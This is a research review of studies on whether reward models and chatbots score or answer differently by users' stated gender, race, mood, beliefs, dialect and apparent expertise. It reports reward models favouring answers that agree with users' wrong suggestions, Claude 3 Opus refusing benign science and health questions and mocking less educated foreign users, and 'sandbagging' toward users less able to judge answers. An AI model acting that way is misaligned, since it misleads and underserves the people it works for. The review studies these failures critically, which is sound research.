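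*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favorably Americans viewed the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Many models predicted that 60% to 80% or more of the public viewed Kamala Harris favorably, when polls showed a nearly even split. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. These are predictions about the public, so they don't show which candidate a model would favor. OpinionQA results are also hard to interpret, because a model that gives "a great deal" a high probability might be expressing an opinion or predicting the most common answer.

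The left-leaning results therefore persist in most of the newer models tested, but it is harder to judge whether opinion drift does. These studies tested finished models without their base models, so they can't show what changed in training. They also measured political positions or predictions about voters instead of comparing the models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups. As a result, they can't show whether current models' opinions are still closest to those of wealthy and well-educated Americans, as those of OpenAI's tuned models were in 2023.

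### The missing link to raters

In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar suggests that the opinions of raters, and even those of the companies that hire them, can influence the opinions models express. Outsiders have trouble telling the two influences apart. If a company tells raters to prefer answers that reflect scientific consensus, a conservative and a liberal rater might choose the same answer about climate change. The trained model would then express the company's policy, and replacing the raters would change its answers little.

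None of these studies compared models that differed only in who had rated the answers, and most had no record of who the raters were. Ryan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI had described the backgrounds of InstructGPT's raters, but that most later datasets of human preferences lacked this information. Without it, researchers cannot link a model's opinions to those of its raters.

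## Whether reward models score the same answer differently for different users

Opinion surveys measure a reward model's default, because the questions contain no information about the person asking. To find out whether a reward model treats users differently, researchers have to change something about the user and keep the answers the same. Experiments have looked at gender and race, psychological state, beliefs and dialect. But some changed the answer instead of the user, and others scored only one answer to each question, so they couldn't show whether changing the user would change which answer scored highest.

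### Stated identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of gender or race to pieces of advice and measured how reward models' scores changed. Much of their data came from Reddit forums, where they counted the comment with more upvotes as the preferred answer. One reward model, based on Llama 2 and trained on a legal advice forum, picked the more popular of two comments 79% of the time.

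The researchers first compared the reward model's scores for copies of the same comment that differed only in their opening phrase. The copy that began "I am a woman." scored higher than the copy with no phrase 99% of the time, and higher than the copy that began "I am a man." 90% of the time. The copy that began "I am black." scored higher than the one that began "I am white." 79% of the time. But the copies that began "I am a man." and "I am white." also scored higher than the copy with no phrase more than 90% of the time. The reward model therefore seems to have given higher scores to comments that stated the writer's identity, and to have scored some identities higher than others.

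These percentages count wins of any size, so they could come from tiny differences in score. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added phrases to pairs of different comments and checked whether the reward model still chose the more popular comment.

| Phrase on the more popular comment | Phrase on the other comment | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
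| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a man." | −0.4 |

In the first row, accuracy fell from 79% to about 61%, so the phrase often outweighed the rest of the comment. On a human resources forum, adding "I am a man." to the more popular comment and "I am a woman." to the other reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

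These effects are large, but the phrase was part of the answer. On Reddit, a comment that begins "I am a woman" describes the person giving the advice, not the person asking for it. A policy trained with this reward model might learn to begin its answers by claiming to be a woman, whoever the user was, but it would not necessarily learn to give women different advice.

The last two rows of the table are closer to the case of a user who has stated their gender, because the phrase gives neither comment an advantage. Accuracy hardly changed in either row. This evidence is indirect, since the phrase was in the comments and changes in individual choices could have cancelled out in the total. Demir and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the race or gender in the prompt.

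Kumar and colleagues trained seven reward models on the legal advice data, each based on a different language model. Before this training, the language models favored different phrases. Flan-T5 strongly favored "white" over "hispanic", for example, while Falcon did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models consistently favored "woman" over "man" and usually favored "black" over the other racial phrases. This suggests that much of what the reward models had in common came from the preference data.

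Reward models trained on Anthropic's data instead usually favored answers with no identity phrase. This makes sense, because a chatbot had written those answers and chatbots don't have a gender or race. But they also tended to favor "white" over "black", which is harder to justify. People's choices between answers can therefore teach a reward model to favor an identity, and which identity it favors may depend on who made the choices. However, the Reddit data came from people voting on one another's comments, and paid raters with written guidelines might choose differently.

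### Psychological state

A user's mood might also affect how a reward model scores an answer. To test this, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, created Chameleon, a dataset of psychological profiles based on 5,001 Reddit posts. They had GPT-4o estimate how each post's writer would answer questionnaires about personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, then sorted the posts into six types. Writers of the "distressed-vulnerable" type, for instance, are anxious and doubt their own abilities, while "driven-assertive" writers are confident and ambitious.

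Harry and colleagues used three posts by each person, each from a different forum, to capture passing states as well as lasting traits. About 95% of people had posts in at least two of the six types. The researchers estimate that roughly 73% of the variation in the profiles was between posts by the same person, but this figure includes measurement error, which could be large. They extracted information from posts in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06.

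In the reward model test, GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions without knowing anything about the user. Of these, 77 came from international opinion surveys and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lend money to relatives who may not pay it back. Three reward models then scored each answer seven times, once with the question alone and six times with a profile card before it. The card introduced "this psychological profile" and listed scores with short descriptions, such as high anxiety.

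The user condition explained 7% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the reward model. The next table shows how the cards changed the average score, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread).

| Reward model | Change for the distressed-vulnerable type | Range across all six types |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
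| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues emphasize that ArmoRM raised scores for distressed users while Skywork lowered them. But Skywork lowered scores by almost the same amount for all six types, including the confident and ambitious one. Its scores seem to have depended mainly on whether a card was present and very little on the psychological state the card described. If all six cards lowered scores by exactly 1.1 standard deviations, the user condition would still explain about 13% of the variation, even though the type of user made no difference. ArmoRM's scores differed more between types, but they rose most for the "self-actualized" type, who is independent and motivated by personal growth.

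A lower score could also be reasonable. Few real users would introduce themselves with a list of questionnaire results, and the card included guidance about emotional expression, communication style and advice on decisions. A reward model might treat this as a request for a personalized answer. GPT-4o wrote its answer without seeing the card, so the answer would then deserve a lower score than it got for the question alone.

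Harry and colleagues conclude that a language model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them. Their experiment can't show this because they scored only one answer to each question. They therefore couldn't tell whether a reward model shifts the scores of all answers equally, which cancels out in training, or changes which answer scores highest.

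A constant shift can still matter outside this kind of training, because developers also use reward models to filter data (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, *One Bias After Another*, 2026). Suppose a developer keeps only conversations whose answers score above the usual average. If the scores follow a bell curve, half of the answers without a card would pass, but only about 14% would if a card lowered scores by 1.1 standard deviations. A similar penalty for real signs of distress could remove many distressed users' conversations from the data, even if the reward model ranked the answers to each user perfectly.

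Harry and colleagues also gave the cards to three language models and had them answer the questions. Answers with a card differed from those without one, but varied little between types of user. The researchers suggest that inconsistent reward models may partly explain this. But they told the language models to answer as the person on the card, not to help that person, so a model that plays an anxious character badly might still respond well to an anxious user.

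### Stated belief

Users often say what they think the answer is, and a reward model that favors agreement with them can make the language model trained on its scores sycophantic. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward models often score answers that agree with the user higher than correct ones, according to Fein and colleagues, who tested whether this was still true of five reward models. Four were close to the best available at the time, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

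Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest. They then added a sentence to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 54", and had the model score the options again. The next table shows how often each model then scored the user's answer highest.

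| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Unlike the Chameleon experiment, this one can show that the reward model's top-ranked answer changes when the user suggests a different one. The reward model scored the same options with and without the suggestion, and it ranked the correct one first without it. Training with such a reward model would therefore push the policy toward agreeing with some users' mistakes.

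The figures for DeBERTa need a different explanation. It originally chose the correct option on every question in the test, but when the user suggested that option, it failed to choose it 40% of the time. Some of its original correct choices may have been lucky guesses, or adding the user's suggestion may have disrupted its scores for reasons that had little to do with agreement.

Some agreement with wrong suggestions could also be reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks option A has a 60% chance of being correct and option B has a 40% chance, and knows that users who suggest one of the two are right 80% of the time. If a user suggests B, the weights are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, which makes B about 73% likely to be correct. The judge should then switch to B, even if A later turns out to be right.

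Fein and colleagues excluded questions that a reward model had answered wrongly, because deferring to the user might then be reasonable. But a reward model can also rank the correct answer first by only a small margin. Measuring that margin before the user suggests another answer would help separate sycophancy from reasonable doubt, since switching to the user's answer would be harder to justify if the margin had been large.

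The researchers then tried to remove the preference for agreement directly from the reward models. As a reward model processes a text, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for answers that agreed with the user and for answers that disagreed, then calculated the difference between the two averages. This gave them a direction associated with agreement. They subtracted the part of each new list that lay along this direction before the reward model turned the list into a score:

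new list = old list − (amount along the agreement direction) × (agreement direction)

This method had worked well for some simpler problems, such as preferences about answer length. When applied to agreement with users, it usually made the reward models less likely to defer to users who were wrong, but also less likely to follow users who were right. The researchers measured the second effect on questions the reward model had originally answered wrongly, where a correct suggestion could help. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork's Qwen 8B model went from accepting 37% of wrong suggestions to 16%, and from 57% of correct ones to 17%. AllenAI's model got worse in both ways on mathematics. Its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

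Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward models represent agreement in much the same way as they represent useful information about the answer. This would make sense if people who suggest an answer are often right. Agreement would then be a sign of a correct answer in the preference data, and a reward model that learned to use it would make better predictions on average.

The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and they accepted between 24% and 43% of wrong suggestions. Even the two with 8 billion parameters differed, at 24% and 31%. The starting model therefore affects how strongly a reward model favors agreement, regardless of who rated the answers. Raters may still cause some of this preference, particularly if they judged replies to their own questions, but experiments on finished reward models can't show how much.

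### Dialect

A user's dialect can reveal something about their background even if they never mention it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compares African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with White Mainstream English, the paper's term for what is often called standard American English.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a collection used to test reward models, which supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They tested each model on the original text and on a version in which rule-based software had rewritten the prompts and both answers in African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 models chose the better answer less often in the rewritten version. The drop ranged from 1 to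 7 percentage points, averaged about 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

Some of the errors could be harmful. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a number higher when the question and answers were in African American Language. When a user wanted help interpreting blood test results, a reward model gave the higher score to an answer that recommended seeing a professional in the mainstream version, but to an enthusiastic offer to review the results in the African American Language version.

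The user's dialect can't have caused the second error, because the rules changed only the answers and left that prompt as it was. The 4-point average therefore combines the effects of the user's dialect and the answer's dialect. To separate them, researchers would have to rewrite the prompt, keep both answers in mainstream English, and see whether the reward model still scored the same one higher.

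The rewriting may also have made the text awkward. In an earlier check of some of the rules, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the rewritten text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model might give a low score to an unnatural sentence in any dialect.

When Mire and colleagues compared scores for the two versions of the answers, all 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their translations. In this comparison, nine reward models scored African American Language higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. The tweets were not answers to prompts, so they are a poor substitute for a conversation with a chatbot. But the mixed result makes it less certain that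 the dialect itself lowered the scores in the first comparison, rather than the software's imitation of it.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether a reply's dialect affects its score. For the same prompt, they compared an answer in mainstream English with the same answer rewritten in African American Language. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations when the prompt was in African American Language and by 0.39 to 0.96 when it was in mainstream English.

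This is mostly a shifted default, since the reward models favor mainstream English whoever is asking. The preference was somewhat weaker in 13 of the 17 models after a prompt in African American Language, so those models may have adapted slightly to the user. Even then, none favored answers in the user's own dialect on average. A policy trained with these reward models could learn to reply to everyone in mainstream English. These comparisons also relied on the software's rewriting, so the true preference may be weaker than measured.

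Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent preference. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words and word fragments that occur only in African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect, than to those that occur only in standard American English. But they penalized the dialect in full reasoning problems, by an amount that varied with the task and the reward model. The score a reward model gives a word by itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will score an answer containing that word. This might also partly explain why Mire and colleagues got such different results for tweets and for answers to prompts.

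Yang also checked whether texts in the two dialects had the same meaning, using a language model that measures how similar two texts are. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones scored 0.41 on average. Texts and their translations by rule-based software scored above 0.98, while tweets and their human translations scored 0.92. A large change in meaning is therefore unlikely to explain the penalties. The software's translations may have scored so high partly because the rules leave many words unchanged.

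The problem probably begins before reward models are trained. Yang calculated how training on the same problem in each dialect would change language models that had only been pretrained. The two changes were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English, so the models already processed the dialects differently before any rater was involved. Preference data may do little to correct this, since Mire and colleagues found that it contains little African American Language.

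### When a score should depend on the user

Harry and colleagues argue that an answer should get the same score whoever asked the question. This rule is sensible for some questions but dangerous for others. Suppose a parent asks what to bake for a school party and mentions that their daughter is allergic to peanuts. A recipe for peanut butter cookies might be the best answer for most parents, but a reward model should score it below almost any safe recipe for this parent.

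Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit because of ordinary wear and tear, and mentions that she is a woman. The answer depends on the law and the lease, and her gender has no bearing on it. A reward model should therefore rank a correct answer and a wrong one in the same order as it would for a man.

The 50 dilemmas in the Chameleon study conflict with the researchers' own rule. Harry and colleagues wrote them so that the right advice would depend on the user's psychology. If an anxious person and a confident one need different advice about lending money to relatives, the same answer can't be equally good for both, and a good reward model should score it differently for each. The user condition explained more of the variation in scores for the dilemmas (22% to 60%) than for the survey questions (3% to 23%). The researchers take this as a sign that the dilemmas better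 reveal how reward models treat different users, but the same pattern would be expected from a reward model that judged the advice well. That second explanation doesn't fit Skywork, whose average scores were nearly the same for six very different types of user.

A cue about the user, such as anxiety, can be relevant to an answer's tone but not to its accuracy. Harry and colleagues describe a professor who gets emails from a student who is sometimes panicked and sometimes confident. A good professor gives the student the same information each time but begins with reassurance when the student is panicking. By this standard, a reward model could reasonably favor the warmer of two correct answers for an anxious user, but it should not favor a warm, incorrect answer over a correct one.

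Researchers could test whether a user's mood changes a reward model's scores by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in correctness and pairs that differ only in tone. Mood should not affect which answer wins when the difference is correctness, but it could when the difference is tone. Developers would have good reason to correct a reward model that chose more wrong answers when users were anxious. If anxiety affected only its choice of tone, they would need to find out whether anxious users liked the result.

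A user's mistaken belief should also affect how a reward model scores correct answers, but it should not raise the score of an answer that agrees with the mistake. If a user writes that 7 times 8 is 54, a reply of "56" is correct, but a reply that points out the error and shows how to get 56 may be more useful. If the user had simply asked for the product, the short reply might be better.

It is harder to say how a reward model should treat dialect. The dialect of a question should not affect whether the answer is safe or accurate, but people may reasonably differ about which dialect they want in reply. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A reward model that favors standard English may therefore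 match what those speakers want. Others might feel differently, and raters who don't speak the dialect can only guess at their preferences. Mire and colleagues argue that speakers of the dialect should have a say in how reward models treat it.

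## Whether simpler answers are rewarded for users who appear less expert

A user's expertise, unlike their race, is often a good reason to change an answer. In the earlier inflation example, a beginner may really be better off with the plain explanation. The concern is that by rewarding plainer wording for some users, developers may also teach a model to leave out facts those users need, or to get them wrong. This could happen in five steps:

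1. A prompt suggests that the user knows little about the subject, perhaps through simple vocabulary, spelling mistakes or a remark such as "I'm new to this".
2. A rater chooses the plainer of two answers because they think the user would prefer it.
3. The plainer answer lacks something the user needs, or contains an error, and the rater doesn't know enough to notice.
4. The reward model learns to score plain answers higher when a prompt contains such cues.
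5. The policy learns to write plain answers for these users and, because the reward model can't tell when an answer has lost something important, drops useful content along with the difficult words.

Some guidelines make raters more likely to reward simpler answers for users who appear less expert. For example, Wang and colleagues told raters to mark down answers much more complex than the prompt led them to expect. But a model could also give beginners less detailed answers without any influence from raters, for instance by imitating web pages where simple questions get short replies.

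### Three answers about canning beans

Suppose a user writes, "I've never canned anything before. How do I can green beans?" A model could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | Pack the beans into clean jars, cover with boiling water and process in a pressure canner at about 116 °C (240 °F). Green beans are a low-acid food, and spores of *Clostridium botulinum* survive at 100 °C and can produce a lethal neurotoxin in the sealed jar. |
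| Plain | Pack the beans into clean jars and cover them with boiling water. Then heat the jars in a pressure canner to about 116 °C (240 °F). Beans have little acid, so some germs can live through boiling (100 °C) and make a deadly poison in the closed jar. |
| Incomplete | Pack the beans into clean jars and cover them with boiling water. Then heat the jars and let them cool. |

The full and plain answers contain the same facts, so a rater who picks the plain one for a beginner is probably helping. The incomplete answer is dangerous because a beginner who reads it will probably boil the jars in an ordinary pot.

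A rater who compares the full answer with the incomplete one could notice the omission, because the full answer mentions the pressure canner. But the rater may not realize how much the canner matters, or may never reach the sentence about spores. De Langis and colleagues found that raters often skip the later parts of answers. If the choice is between the plain answer and the incomplete one, a rater who thinks boiling is enough might consider them equally good. NVIDIA's rule for ties would then favor the incomplete answer because it is shorter. The omission is hardest to notice when neither answer mentions the canner.

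A reward model could favor the incomplete answer even if no rater did. Plain answers in preference data are probably shorter on average and contain fewer technical terms. A reward model trained on raters' choices of plain answers for beginners might learn to reward shortness or the absence of technical terms instead of clarity. The reward in *RephQA* (2025), which concerns answers to public health questions, could cause a similar problem. It rises as an answer's estimated reading level approaches sixth grade and as its share of professional terms falls. The formula would not penalize an answer for leaving out the pressure canner, so *RephQA* examines whether training with this reward preserves the quality of the content.

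### Wrong answers for less educated users

The best-known evidence that models give worse answers to users who appear less expert concerns errors and refusals, not plain wording. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, compared models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user placed before them. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One biography introduced Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who had little schooling and liked fishing, fixing old cars and whittling. Another introduced Alexei, from a Russian village, who described similar interests in imperfect English.

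To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The next table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly with these biographies.

| Model | No biography | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
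| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by only 4 for the less educated American. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 78.2% to 66.2% for the Iranian and to 74.1% for the American. Low education therefore mattered much more when the user was Iranian than when the user was American. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with these biographies, though it fell by 2 to 3 points on SciQ with another set of biographies describing less educated users.

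Llama's results don't fit an explanation based on education. Its accuracy on SciQ fell with every biography in the table, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA it did better with all four biographies than with none, and best for the less educated Iranian.

The way a biography was written may have mattered more than the user's education. In another experiment, the researchers adapted biographies of real doctoral students, and Llama answered 89% to 90% of SciQ questions correctly for the Americans, over 20 points better than for the educated American in the table. A gap this large is hard to reconcile with the 2026 version of the paper, in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic differences between the human-written and generated biographies.

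Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. The researchers counted only correct answers as successes, so refusals probably explain part of the drop in accuracy. One question asked what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. Claude answered "nuclear" when there was no biography, but told the less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It also refused some questions about anatomy and women's health.

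When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. Some of Claude's replies imitated a foreign accent or a rural American dialect.

Several of these replies sound as if the user were speaking. When asked about the amniotic egg, Claude replied that it had never heard of such fancy terms and knew more about car repair and whittling, which were Jimmy's interests. It seems to have treated the biography as a character to play, and a character with little schooling might be expected to get science questions wrong. The prompt was just the biography followed by the question, with no instruction about how to use the former. Role-play can't explain all of these replies, because another one addressed the user as "Alexei"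 and gave him the correct answer in an imitation accent.

### The proposed explanation

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that biases in the training data and human feedback may each explain part of the problem. They argue that raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that confirm their existing beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. A model trained on their choices may learn to give less accurate answers to less educated users.

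This argument is missing a step, because raters' own mistaken beliefs would change the default answer for every user. For the effect to be limited to less educated users, raters would have to favor the misconception when the user seems likely to believe it, or write questions whose wording reveals their own lack of expertise. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested neither possibility. They examined finished models, so they had no ratings or reward model to check.

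They also suggest that training with human feedback might teach models to withhold information from people they could mislead. Claude sometimes gave this reason itself, telling a user that a question seemed outside their experience and that it didn't want to guess. But models don't reliably explain their own behavior, and this explanation is also untested.

GPT-4 was also trained with human feedback, so such training doesn't always produce large effects of this kind. A wrong option in a multiple-choice question is no simpler than the right one, so even if raters caused Claude's errors, those errors wouldn't show that raters had rewarded simple language.

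### A study that found no effect

Both this study and a later one followed up on a claim by Ethan Perez and colleagues about "sandbagging", their word for a model giving worse answers when the user seems less able to judge them. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the earlier work compared only very educated and very uneducated users on TruthfulQA, used models that weren't public, and didn't report how the models performed without a user biography.

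Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to reproduce the effect with six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They hand-picked 750 tasks from five collections because many of the published tasks contained mistakes. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower with a biography of either a highly or a poorly educated user than with no biography. The models did 0.1 points better for the poorly educated users than for the highly educated ones. None of these differences was statistically significant.

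| | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Vaugrante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,817 questions about science facts and common misconceptions | 750 tasks, mainly common sense, arithmetic and other reasoning |
| Biographies | Users from several countries, some with imperfect English | Sample biographies of a molecular biologist from Texas and a man from Memphis who left school after third grade |
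| Instructions to the model | Give only one of the answer choices | Solve the task and write the final answer after a marker |
| Repetition | Four runs with the models' default randomness | Randomness set to zero |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the first study, Claude's SciQ score was only 2.4 points lower for the less educated user when both users were American. Vaugrante and colleagues' sample biographies also describe Americans, so their test could have missed an effect that appears mainly for less educated foreigners. Their overall comparison also combines six models, so if Claude's score had fallen by 4 points and the other five had not changed, the average would have fallen by less than 0.7 points.

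The instructions may also matter, since the models in the second study could work through a problem before answering, while those in the first were supposed to give only their choice. In one of Vaugrante and colleagues' examples, the man from Memphis asks Llama 3 8B which of several US states comes first alphabetically. The model called itself "a simple fella from Memphis" and reasoned in dialect that Alabama comes before Alaska. It was again playing the user's part, but it still got this easy question right.

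Vaugrante and colleagues' results make it unlikely that mentioning low education substantially lowers accuracy in most models and on most tasks. They don't show whether Claude 3 Opus did worse on factual questions for a particular kind of foreign user. Both studies used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times.

### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2026 cover longer answers, where a model can omit information without making a mistake. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models for help with quitting smoking. They wrote introductions for twelve users of different ages, some of whom claimed to be experts. They checked each answer for seven kinds of information, such as nicotine patches and gum, prescription drugs, and withdrawal symptoms.

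Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer of these seven facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 2.74 facts for experts and 4.17 for novices. It gave a 40-year-old lung specialist who secretly smoked only two of the facts, in a reply that dwelt on the shame health workers may feel about smoking. GPT-5.5 was the exception, averaging 4.92 for experts and 4.72 for novices.

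This is the opposite of what the simplification hypothesis predicts. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models treated users who claimed expertise as already knowing the basics. A lung specialist, for example, knows that nicotine patches exist. The seven categories also cover mostly basic information, so the count could miss more advanced details. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote longer answers for experts, which might have contained such details. The two Claude models did not, so this explanation is less convincing for them.

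All six models told novices more often than experts to see a doctor or consult someone else. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of answers to novices and 26% of answers to experts. The models may treat novices as less able to handle information, but a lung specialist has less need to be told to ask a doctor. The users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the researchers don't attribute any of the differences in the answers to expertise alone.

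Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, found a pattern closer to what the hypothesis predicts. They wrote different versions of 60 low-risk medical questions, trying to keep the information the user needed the same. Some versions were clear and used correct medical terms, while others were less technical and less organized, to suggest a user with low health literacy. They also varied how formal the wording was and asked the questions in English and Chinese.

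Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, omitted more key information and offered fewer concrete next steps when the user's wording suggested low health literacy. None tended to refuse or add many warnings, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

In this study, a language model scored completeness using a checklist for each question. Its scores exactly matched human reviewers' scores in about 83% of a sample, and the rest differed by at most one point on a five-point scale. A more serious problem is that the prompts with better medical language also gave clearer details about the situation. Models might have answered them more fully because the questions were easier to understand, regardless of what the wording suggested about the user.

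The two medical studies can both be right, because Yousefi and colleagues changed what users said about themselves, while Xu and colleagues changed how users asked. A model may skip the basics for someone who claims to know them, yet also give less information to someone who asks in a vague or disorganized way. Results for one kind of cue may not apply to another. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, give an example, though they studied race and nationality, not education. Two smaller models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American Vernacular English.

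Fluency in English also affects the answers users get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected responses from 34 openly available models to about 191,000 variants of real requests for help with writing. The quality of the responses differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The models reproduced broad features of the prompts, such as the vocabulary and the way users presented their ideas, but not the spelling mistakes. This imitation could come from pretraining, where a model learns to continue a text in the same style. If so, a clumsily written prompt could get a simpler answer even if every rater had preferred a sophisticated one.

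None of the four studies traced the differences to raters. They show that current models can still give different users different amounts or qualities of help, but whether apparent beginners get more or less depends on the study.

### What raters know about beginners

A rater who chooses an answer on a beginner's behalf has to recognize that the user is a beginner and know what beginners want. Users' descriptions of their own expertise are a reasonable guide to whether they are beginners. In *ExPerT* (2026), people rated their expertise in three subjects and then took nine-question quizzes. Those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7 in each subject, while self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8.

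Most prompts don't describe the user, and expertise is harder to judge from the question alone. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) points out that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web. It also found that language models often gave different estimates of a user's expertise when asked about the same question again. Models that replace human raters may therefore treat the same user as a beginner in one comparison and an expert in the next. This would weaken any link between expertise cues and plain answers in the data, unless the developer took a majority vote over several estimates, which made them much more consistent.

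It is also uncertain whether beginners want simpler answers. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) compared users' apparent expertise with that of the chatbot they were talking to. Users tended to be more satisfied when the chatbot answered at a proficient or expert level, whatever their own level. But novices had relatively longer conversations when it answered at a novice or beginner level. They may have found those answers easier to discuss, or the answers may have been less complete and led to more questions. An expert can explain things in plain words, so satisfaction with expert answers doesn't show that novices like technical language.

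If a rater believed that beginners always prefer novice-level answers, when most would be happier with a clear answer from an expert, the rater's choices would train the reward model on a preference that most beginners don't have. Asking beginners to rate answers to their own questions could avoid this mistake, but they might be even less able than other raters to notice a missing fact or an error.

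Liking an answer is also different from being helped by it. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned a problem-solving strategy with or without explanations. Explanations written by a language model got high ratings from language models acting as judges, but learners who received them did no better than those who worked out the strategy themselves. Short explanations by human experts helped people who had done better at the start. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups, and it doesn't support the idea that brevity mainly helps beginners. The study does suggest that a judge can reward a well-organized explanation that teaches the reader little.

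People may also prefer answers that contain less of the information they need. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compares two systems that search for documents and write answers from them. On 13 of 17 topics in the first batch, people preferred the system that covered less of the required information. Its answers were easier to read on every topic, which could explain the preference. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because people did not prefer the system more strongly on topics where its readability advantage was larger, and in a second batch they slightly preferred the other system.

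That result shows that people judging an answer as a whole can favor some other quality over its content, though it involves no guess about the user's expertise. Raters can also reward things they haven't checked, as Anthropic's early raters did when they chose replies with web links that didn't work. A rater without a background in food safety might make a similar mistake with the beans. But raters may find answers to beginners' questions easier to check than answers to experts' questions, which would make the third step of the hypothesis less likely for simple subjects.

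Reward models may also have trouble learning that some users should get plainer answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) studied reward models trained on the PRISM data. Its results suggest that these models more easily predicted choices they had not been trained on when the preferred answer was much longer or more complex than the other. When the preferred answer was much shorter or simpler, training on that particular comparison helped more. A reward model might therefore need many consistent examples to learn to favor plain answers for beginners, as an exception to a general preference for complexity.

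### A direct test

No published study seems to have kept the answers the same and tested whether raters or reward models favor the plainer one when the user appears less expert. Researchers could do this with the canning example by writing the full and plain answers once, then changing only the sentence before the question. One version would begin "I've never canned anything before" and the other "I've taught canning for years". Each rater would see only one version, so they couldn't guess the experiment's purpose. The reward model would score both answers under both versions.

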